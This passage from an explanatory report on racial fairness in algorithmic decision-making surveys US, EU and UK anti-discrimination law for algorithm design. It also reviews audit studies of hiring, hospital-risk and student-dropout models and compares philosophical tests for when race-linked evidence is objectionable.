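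One sentence in the opinion also threatens designs that Kim considers safe, because it classes race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". On that view, a hospital that changed its label to select more Black patients would be discriminating against white patients. A hospital that changed the label because cost is a poor measure of illness would have a much better defence, so it should keep the evidence it relied on.

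### AI that the federal government buys

A separate White House order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lists the incorporation of concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" among the ways diversity policies can distort AI. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

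The government's stated reason is accuracy, and the order cites a model that changed the race of popes and Vikings in images. A critic in Tech Policy Press objects that the order wrongly treats acknowledging bias as ideological distortion. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that federal AI tools may suppress references to systemic racism.

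The order does not ban language models from discussing systemic racism. A model that used sound evidence to answer a question about closed clinics would satisfy the truth-seeking principle. A hidden instruction to attribute every racial gap to systemic racism would probably violate the neutrality principle, and would often produce wrong answers. But the order never defines systemic racism, and a vendor that breaks the rules can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model, so some vendors may find it safer to avoid the topic.

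The two principles apply to language models, so they do not cover a hospital's risk score. However, the order tells officials to set out when agencies should consider applying them to other AI. The order does not regulate private sales.

### The states

States have their own discrimination laws, which a president cannot repeal. In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, defend disparate-impact liability as a longstanding and constitutional way to find hidden barriers. They say that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and they recommend collecting data to check whether policies are fair. The guidance creates no new duties, but it shows that employers in those states still face enforcement. According to the National Association of Realtors, the April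 2025 order told the U.S. attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides such state laws.

Colorado has retreated from a broader approach. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but a replacement signed on 14 May 2026 dropped that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The duties in the replacement law begin on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them.

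Colorado's new law, summarised in the General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job, loan or medical care. Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for human review and correct errors in their personal data. The right to correct data would help a patient whose file contains a wrong diagnosis, but not one whose illness no clinic ever recorded. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law settles how courts divide fault between the system's developer and the company using it. It also voids contract clauses that would protect a party from paying for its own discriminatory use, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

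### The European Union and Britain

European law restricts the collection of racial data more tightly than American law does, so even measuring a disparity requires designers to plan ahead. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process racial data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the racial data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, so designers should check which version is in force.

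A law that allows designers to test an algorithm for racial bias doesn't thereby allow them to use race in its decisions. The EU's Racial Equality Directive forbids direct discrimination. It also forbids indirect discrimination, unless the rule that causes it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. But the directive lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race, so whether a hospital could give weight to race in an algorithm depends partly on national law.

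In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Under this public sector equality duty, they must consider the effects of a decision, but they don't have to reach a particular result. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without adequately checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. A public hospital that never checked its algorithm's scores for racial gaps would risk a similar ruling.

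The Equality Act also allows proportionate action to help a group overcome a disadvantage. In hiring, however, an employer may prefer someone from a disadvantaged group only to break a tie between equally qualified candidates, and not as a general policy.

### Which designs survive, and why designers turn to place

The table gives the likely position for each design. The answer for a particular system depends on who runs it and what it decides.

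| Design | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring racial gaps | Generally lawful | Lawful under strict data rules | Lawful, and public bodies may have to do it |
| Choosing a more accurate label | Generally lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Using race in training only | Unsettled, and safest when it corrects a documented fault | Possible under the same data rules | Possible under data protection law |
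| Setting thresholds by race | Usually unlawful | Needs a basis in national law | Only as proportionate positive action |
| Reserving places by race | Usually unlawful | Needs a basis in national law | Usually unlawful in hiring, with some room in services |
| Reserving places by deprivation | Generally lawful, but open to challenge if the aim is racial balance | Lawful if it does not unfairly disadvantage a racial group | Same as in the EU |

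Courts uphold the use of neighbourhood deprivation more often than the use of race because an address does not classify anyone by race. Even Supreme Court justices who opposed racial preferences have accepted policies that avoid classifying individuals by race. Antonin Scalia thought a state could favour small or new businesses to help people whom discrimination had kept out of public contracts. Anthony Kennedy thought schools could consider the racial make-up of neighbourhoods when choosing building sites. Texas guaranteed university places to the top tenth of each high school class, which brought in more Black and Hispanic students because the schools were segregated.

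Place-based measures may lose some of their legal advantage over racial ones. To support its claim about racial balance, the Office of Legal Counsel cites Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school board's admissions policy. The dissent is not binding, but it shows how opponents could attack a place-based measure that a designer adopted as a substitute for a racial one. Such measures can also miss many of the people a racial measure would reach.

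A place-based design is easiest to defend when the place is part of the mechanism. For example, the health service can use the recording rate of the district that lost its hospital to correct that district's records. The model needs no data on patients' race, and the service would have the same reason to make the correction if everyone in the district were white.

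## Testing the system and deciding whether to use it

A lawful design can still fail the people its designers wanted to help. Before the health service relies on its model, it has to test the whole system, including what staff do with the scores. It also has to decide whether a model is the right response to the problem.

### Which decisions to count together

The set of decisions an auditor compares can hide a disparity between groups. Suppose one company screens applicants for a warehouse and a bank, an example adapted from Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. The company recommends 60 of 100 white applicants for each job, but 80 of 100 Black applicants for the warehouse and 40 of 100 for the bank. If an auditor pools the two jobs, each group has 120 recommendations from 200 applications. For the bank job, however, it recommends Black applicants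 at only two thirds of the white rate, well below the four-fifths threshold in the American guidelines.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a similar pattern in real data. They studied 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants play computer games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, then recommends applicants who score above 0.5. Employers usually reject the rest.

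| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate relative to white applicants, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to such a position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if these positions had treated the group like the most favoured one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

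The pooled figures pass the four-fifths test, as they had in the vendor's earlier analysis. Sorting the jobs into broad occupations also hid almost all of the adverse impact. This adverse impact occurred even though the vendor tries to remove it from every model it builds. New York City regulates hiring algorithms, but its official guidance appears to let auditors pool a vendor's data from many employers, which could hide the same problem.

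The training method may help explain the gaps. If discrimination shaped who already works in a role, a model that looks for similar people could pass it on, though the study did not test this.

When the data is split across hundreds of positions, some will show a large gap by chance. The researchers corrected for this. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. They also had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who gave their race, and most applicants did not give it. An auditor should therefore analyse each position separately, correct for the number of comparisons, and report how many positions had too little data to judge.

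### Rejection by every employer

Someone who applies for several jobs through pymetrics may not get separate judgements, because the company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If every application carried the average 41.8% risk of rejection and the results were independent, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found that repeated rejection was more common than chance would predict, however many applications people made.

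An earlier experiment sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms and found that repeated rejection was about as common as chance predicts. The contrast suggests that the shared vendor is responsible, but differences in applicants' ability could also explain part of it. The experimenters made their fictitious applicants equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ, and a weak candidate can expect several rejections even from unconnected employers. The study of real applicants had no independent measure of ability, so it could not determine how much of the pattern ability explains.

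Researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results would have received at least 52 recommendations, but nobody applies for 495 jobs. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

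A single employer's records cannot show this kind of exclusion. To find out whether it affects one racial group more than others, an auditor has to follow the same people across employers, as an iterated audit follows them from one decision to the next.

### An outcome the model was not trained on

An audit can cover the right decisions and still measure them against a bad label. UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, predicts which patients will have an unplanned admission or emergency visit in the next year, much like the hospital with 300 places. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, compared its predictions with what happened to 114,311 patients. BE-FAIR is a nine-step procedure that also covers who joins the design team, how the health system has treated local communities, and how staff approach patients.

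The scores exaggerated everyone's risk because the developers had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without the event it was meant to predict. But the exaggeration was smaller for some groups. At the same score, Black patients had roughly 14% higher odds of an unplanned admission than white patients. Patients from the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods had roughly 19% higher odds than those from the healthiest quarter.

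The model does better for Black patients on another measure, the share of later admissions it finds. At the score that prompts staff to consider contacting a patient, it found 51% of admissions for Black patients, 39% for white patients and 35% for Hispanic patients. Black patients had twice the admission rate of white patients, so more of them had high scores. An auditor could truthfully report either that the model understates Black patients' risk relative to white patients' or that it finds a larger share of Black patients' admissions.

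Both measures depend on hospital visits, which are also what the model predicts, so neither would reveal need that never led to a visit. The health system had chosen this outcome in advance because it wanted fewer unplanned visits, and the team did not check the scores against a separate measure of illness.

The team also dropped 31,470 patients, about a fifth of the original sample, because their records lacked a score, gender, race or neighbourhood. It found no substantial difference between these patients and the rest. But people with incomplete records may be the ones a health system has served worst, so an auditor should try to reach some of them directly.

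### How much depends on an assumption

When no outside measurement exists, the health service can at least find out which assumptions matter. In the example of one remaining place, a patient in group b has a score of 0.24 and a patient in group a has 0.35. If clinics record a share r of need in group b, the first patient should get the place when

0.24 / r > 0.35, so r < 0.69

If all the plausible estimates of r lie between 50% and 65%, the service does not need to know which is right. If they range from 60% to 80%, it should get a better estimate before using the correction.

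Assumptions can also interact. Suppose clinics wrongly list 2% of the people in group b who do not need care. The corrected score is then (0.24 − 0.02) / (r − 0.02), and who gets the place changes when r is about 65% instead of 69%. The service should therefore vary its assumptions together as well as one at a time.

A wrong assumption about who is disadvantaged can do more damage than a wrong number. Many colleges buy software that flags students who may drop out, and they can adjust the output but not the vendor's model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six methods of adjusting the output on 42,138 students, using a stand-in for the vendor's model that they built from an Ontario college's records. The study covered gender, age and residency but not race, where the same mistakes could occur.

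Two of the methods, as the researchers implemented them, favour whichever group is smaller. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One of these methods raised the international figure to 95.6%, and the system then failed to flag 77.3% of the international students who were going to fail or leave, up from 56.3%.

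The researchers ran both methods again, this time favouring the group with the lower predicted success rate. One method narrowed the gap from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, but it also missed more struggling domestic students. The other changed no predictions. McConvey and colleagues point out that a low predicted rate doesn't prove that a group is disadvantaged either. A college has to decide whether a group is disadvantaged from what it knows about its students.

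A third method predicted success for almost everyone, which nearly closed the gender gap in how often the model recognised students who would succeed. But the share of struggling students the model missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the gap on the college's dashboard shrinks while students are no better off, or worse off. Another method brought predicted success close to 50% in every group, so at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have had to contact 100 students in the first weeks of term.

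### What happens after deployment

None of these studies shows whether the people affected ended up better off. Bommasani and colleagues did not know whom the employers finally hired. The Ontario college had no record of which students had received help, so an earlier warning may have helped some of those who succeeded. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether patients' health improved. They do report that staff trained in the history of discrimination began phoning patients at different times of the month, and that managers kept the old outreach threshold partly because staff could not contact more people.

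After the algorithm scores a patient, the hospital should record whether a doctor approved the patient, whether staff reached them, whether they accepted, and how their health changed. It should compare these figures by race and by district. In the Pittsburgh drug lottery, for example, Black patients fell behind only after the offers went out.

The hospital also needs a comparison group, because a successful programme can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose the model predicts 60 admissions among 100 patients, and extra care prevents 20 of them. The records then show 40 admissions, and an auditor might conclude that the model overestimates risk. If the hospital randomly chooses which patients with the same score receive extra care, it can compare them with those who don't and measure the programme's effect. Without this comparison, the hospital may repeat the mistake of police who use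 their own records to decide where to patrol.

### Language models that should notice a difference

Most fairness tests for language models check that an answer stays the same when a person's race or sex changes. These tests are wrong for questions whose correct answer depends on race or sex. For example, only Black kidney transplant candidates can claim waiting time they lost because of the old kidney function formula, so a chatbot that gives every kidney patient the same advice about claiming it would be wrong.

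*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) tested ten models on about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some questions concern facts, such as the American military draft, which applies to men but not women. Others concern values, such as whether it does more harm to call Muslims terrorists than to call girls terrorists. The benchmark measures how often a model distinguishes between groups when it should, and whether it does so only then. The second measure is needed because a model could pass the first by always treating groups differently.

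The researchers found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness, and that methods meant to reduce bias can weaken that awareness. Newer models may perform differently, so a hospital that buys one can test it with its own paired questions. Half should have answers that depend on race, each with a documented reason, and half should not.

### Starting from the inequality

Tests of this kind assume that an institution has good reason to build the system. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that designers usually start in the wrong place. The argument has five steps:

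1. Groups differ in quantities such as the risk of reoffending partly because of past and present discrimination. Better measurement would not remove these differences.
2. A rule that judges everyone accurately by such a quantity passes the disadvantage on. Even a perfect risk score would lead courts to jail a larger share of Black defendants.
3. The usual fairness criteria look only at what goes into a decision and what comes out. They leave out how the groups came to differ and what happens to people after an unfavourable decision.
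4. A method that cannot represent the causes of an injustice cannot identify its remedies.
5. Reformers should therefore start with the inequality, choose a reform, and only then ask whether an algorithm would help.

Green would ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both questions is no, the ordinary fairness criteria are appropriate. Otherwise, reformers can reduce the difference before the decision is made, or reduce the harm the decision does.

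For courts, reducing the difference could mean better housing and education, or repealing laws that criminalised minorities' behaviour. Reducing the harm could mean jailing fewer people before trial. According to Green, several places stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not increase. An algorithm might still be useful, for example to find people who are entitled to have old criminal records cleared.

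The argument depends on the causal claim in its first step, and that claim needs evidence in each new case. Green cites research on crime, but a designer could not assume that the claim holds for every gap in a hospital's data. The fourth step is a sound criticism of demographic parity or calibration, but it is too strong as a criticism of formal models in general, because designers can include a remedy such as transport among a model's options.

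Green also says that this approach escapes the conflict between fairness criteria, but it does so only to the extent that the reforms work. The conflict disappears if the groups come to have equal risks, and matters much less if a high score leads to help instead of jail. The hospital still has 300 places to fill this year, and the groups still have different admission rates.

### Judging an algorithm by its effect on stratification

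Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, would still test the algorithm, but for whether its use harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, the ranking of racial groups by wealth, status and power. They conclude that such use is racially discriminatory. They start from the philosopher Charles Mills's view that racism is an unequal structure of power, which people can sustain without bad intentions. The same error can harm groups differently depending on their level in that structure, but parity criteria count it the same way whoever suffers it.

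A perfectly accurate algorithm can fail this test. If a company promotes few Black employees because of discrimination, a model that correctly predicts promotions will recommend hiring fewer Black applicants. Car insurance is another example. Insurers consider a premium fair if it matches the expected cost of a driver's claims. Poorer people tend to have lower credit scores and to claim for small losses that others would pay for themselves, so accurate pricing charges them more and makes them poorer. Because Black Americans are poorer on average, this would widen the racial wealth gap.

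The test can also require unequal treatment. Kassam and Marino endorse a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to set a higher risk threshold for Black suspects than for white suspects, because jailing someone does more damage to a surrounding community that already has many people in prison. Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, objects that a benefit to some members of a group cannot make up for unfairness to others. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness between individuals may not be the central value in opposing racism.

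That reply is consistent, but it leaves out the white suspect who goes to jail with a score that would have freed a Black suspect. That person has a complaint even if the policy reduces stratification. Such thresholds would also face serious legal obstacles in the United States. The test also has no unit of measurement. An insurer could compare the wealth gap under two pricing rules, but a hiring algorithm might narrow the gap in employment while widening the gap in pay. The proposal works better as a reason to examine effects beyond the decision than as a rule for choosing between designs.

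### Would the evidence survive without the injustice?

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) offers a more specific test, which concerns the evidence behind a prediction. It compares two ways of directing police. One uses old crime records to predict where crimes will happen. The other uses cameras, spread evenly over the city, to respond to crimes people have just reported. Both may send more officers to minority neighbourhoods and lead them to stop innocent residents. Yet many people find the predictions more objectionable, and the usual fairness criteria do not explain why.

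The explanation that Loi and colleagues propose is that the crime records are informative only because of injustice. Their test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice, and ask whether the evidence would still predict the outcome.
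4. The evidence passes if it would, and fails if it would not.

One explanation of violent crime runs from redlining and segregation, through poor schools and scarce jobs, to concentrated poverty. Without that history, an address would probably be of little use in predicting future crime, so the records fail the test. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass, because crowds would attract thieves in a just city too. A run of burglaries on one street over a few nights also passes. Camera footage passes because a camera would record an offender in any society.

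What the evidence is used for also matters, as an example from health care shows. Suppose 30% of patients with unstable housing miss the follow-up appointments that a drug requires, compared with 10% of other patients. If everyone had a stable home and transport to the clinic, perhaps 10% of both groups would miss appointments, and housing history would no longer predict who did. Housing history therefore fails the test, so a hospital should hesitate to use it to refuse the drug. But the same failure strengthens the case for using it to offer transport or help with storing medicines. The table applies the test to both fields.

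| Evidence and use | Still predictive without the injustice? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Old records of violent crime, used to send patrols | Probably not | A reason for caution |
| The same records, used to choose where to improve street lighting | Probably not | An added reason to act |
| Footage of a crime, used to send officers | Yes | No added objection |
| Unstable housing, used to refuse a drug | No | A reason for caution |
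| Unstable housing, used to offer support | No | An added reason to act |
| Diabetes that makes a drug less effective, used to choose treatment | Yes | No added objection |

The last row is the most debatable. A patient may have diabetes because of injustice, in which case refusing the drug adds to the disadvantage. Loi and colleagues accept this but point out that transport cannot make the drug work better in the patient's body. Giving the drug to someone it will not help does nothing for the disadvantaged.

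The test avoids one difficulty with counterfactual fairness, because it involves imagining that an unjust practice is removed instead of that someone's race is changed. It still requires a judgement about a world that nobody can observe. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that people can be confident that in a just society cameras would work and postal codes would predict credit risk less well.

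A yes-or-no answer is often too crude, however. If removing the injustice cut the effect of unstable housing from tripling the risk to raising it by half, unstable housing would still be evidence of risk, but much weaker evidence. Punishment and support can also be hard to tell apart. A college that flags a student for extra tutoring means to help, but the student may take it as a sign that they don't belong.

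The test also covers only evidence that is informative because of injustice. In the district that lost its hospital, injustice makes the evidence misleading. A lack of admissions there is weak evidence of good health, but it would be stronger evidence if the hospital had stayed open. This evidence would pass the test, yet a model that relied on it would still overlook sick people. The health service therefore has to check its label first, and then ask whether it should act on an accurate prediction.

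### Compared with what?

Defenders of algorithms reply that the alternative is usually human discretion, which is harder to inspect. Green quotes researchers who think algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles". The hiring study supports part of this reply. The vendor could run hundreds of models on the same applicants and would get the same answers if it ran them again, which no group of recruiters could do. An explicit rule, such as the race multiplier for kidney function, is also easier to find and change than the habits of individual doctors or managers.

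But being able to audit a model in principle is of little use without access to it. Pymetrics chose to share its data, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. The Ontario college could not see how its vendor's model worked. McConvey and colleagues therefore recommend contracts that require regular audits, make the vendor disclose how it built the model, and give the college a right to have it retrained. An institution has the most power to demand these terms before it signs. It should also consider how many employers use the same vendor, because one vendor's mistake can affect them all, while recruiters at different firms may make different mistakes.

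Defenders also point out that rejecting an algorithm leaves the existing institution in place. Refusing to buy a risk score does not reopen a hospital or release anyone from jail. Green replies that a flawed algorithm and the status quo are not the only options. This reply works better for a legislature, which can change the law, than for a ward manager who has to fill places this month.

The hospital can compare the options using the earlier example of 100 places, in which poor access to clinics makes each place in group b less effective. Suppose staff now give 80 places to group a and 20 to group b, which prevents 79 admissions. The best possible model would move some places to group b and prevent 79.5 admissions. Providing transport to the clinics would prevent 83, even if staff kept the current allocation. Using both transport and the model would prevent 87.5.

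In this case the hospital should pay for transport first, if it has the money, and then use a model to improve the allocation. If it cannot afford transport, a model that prevents only half an admission more may not be worth its cost. The answer would be different at a hospital whose staff allocated places much less well, so each hospital needs to measure what its staff achieve now before it can say what a model would add.
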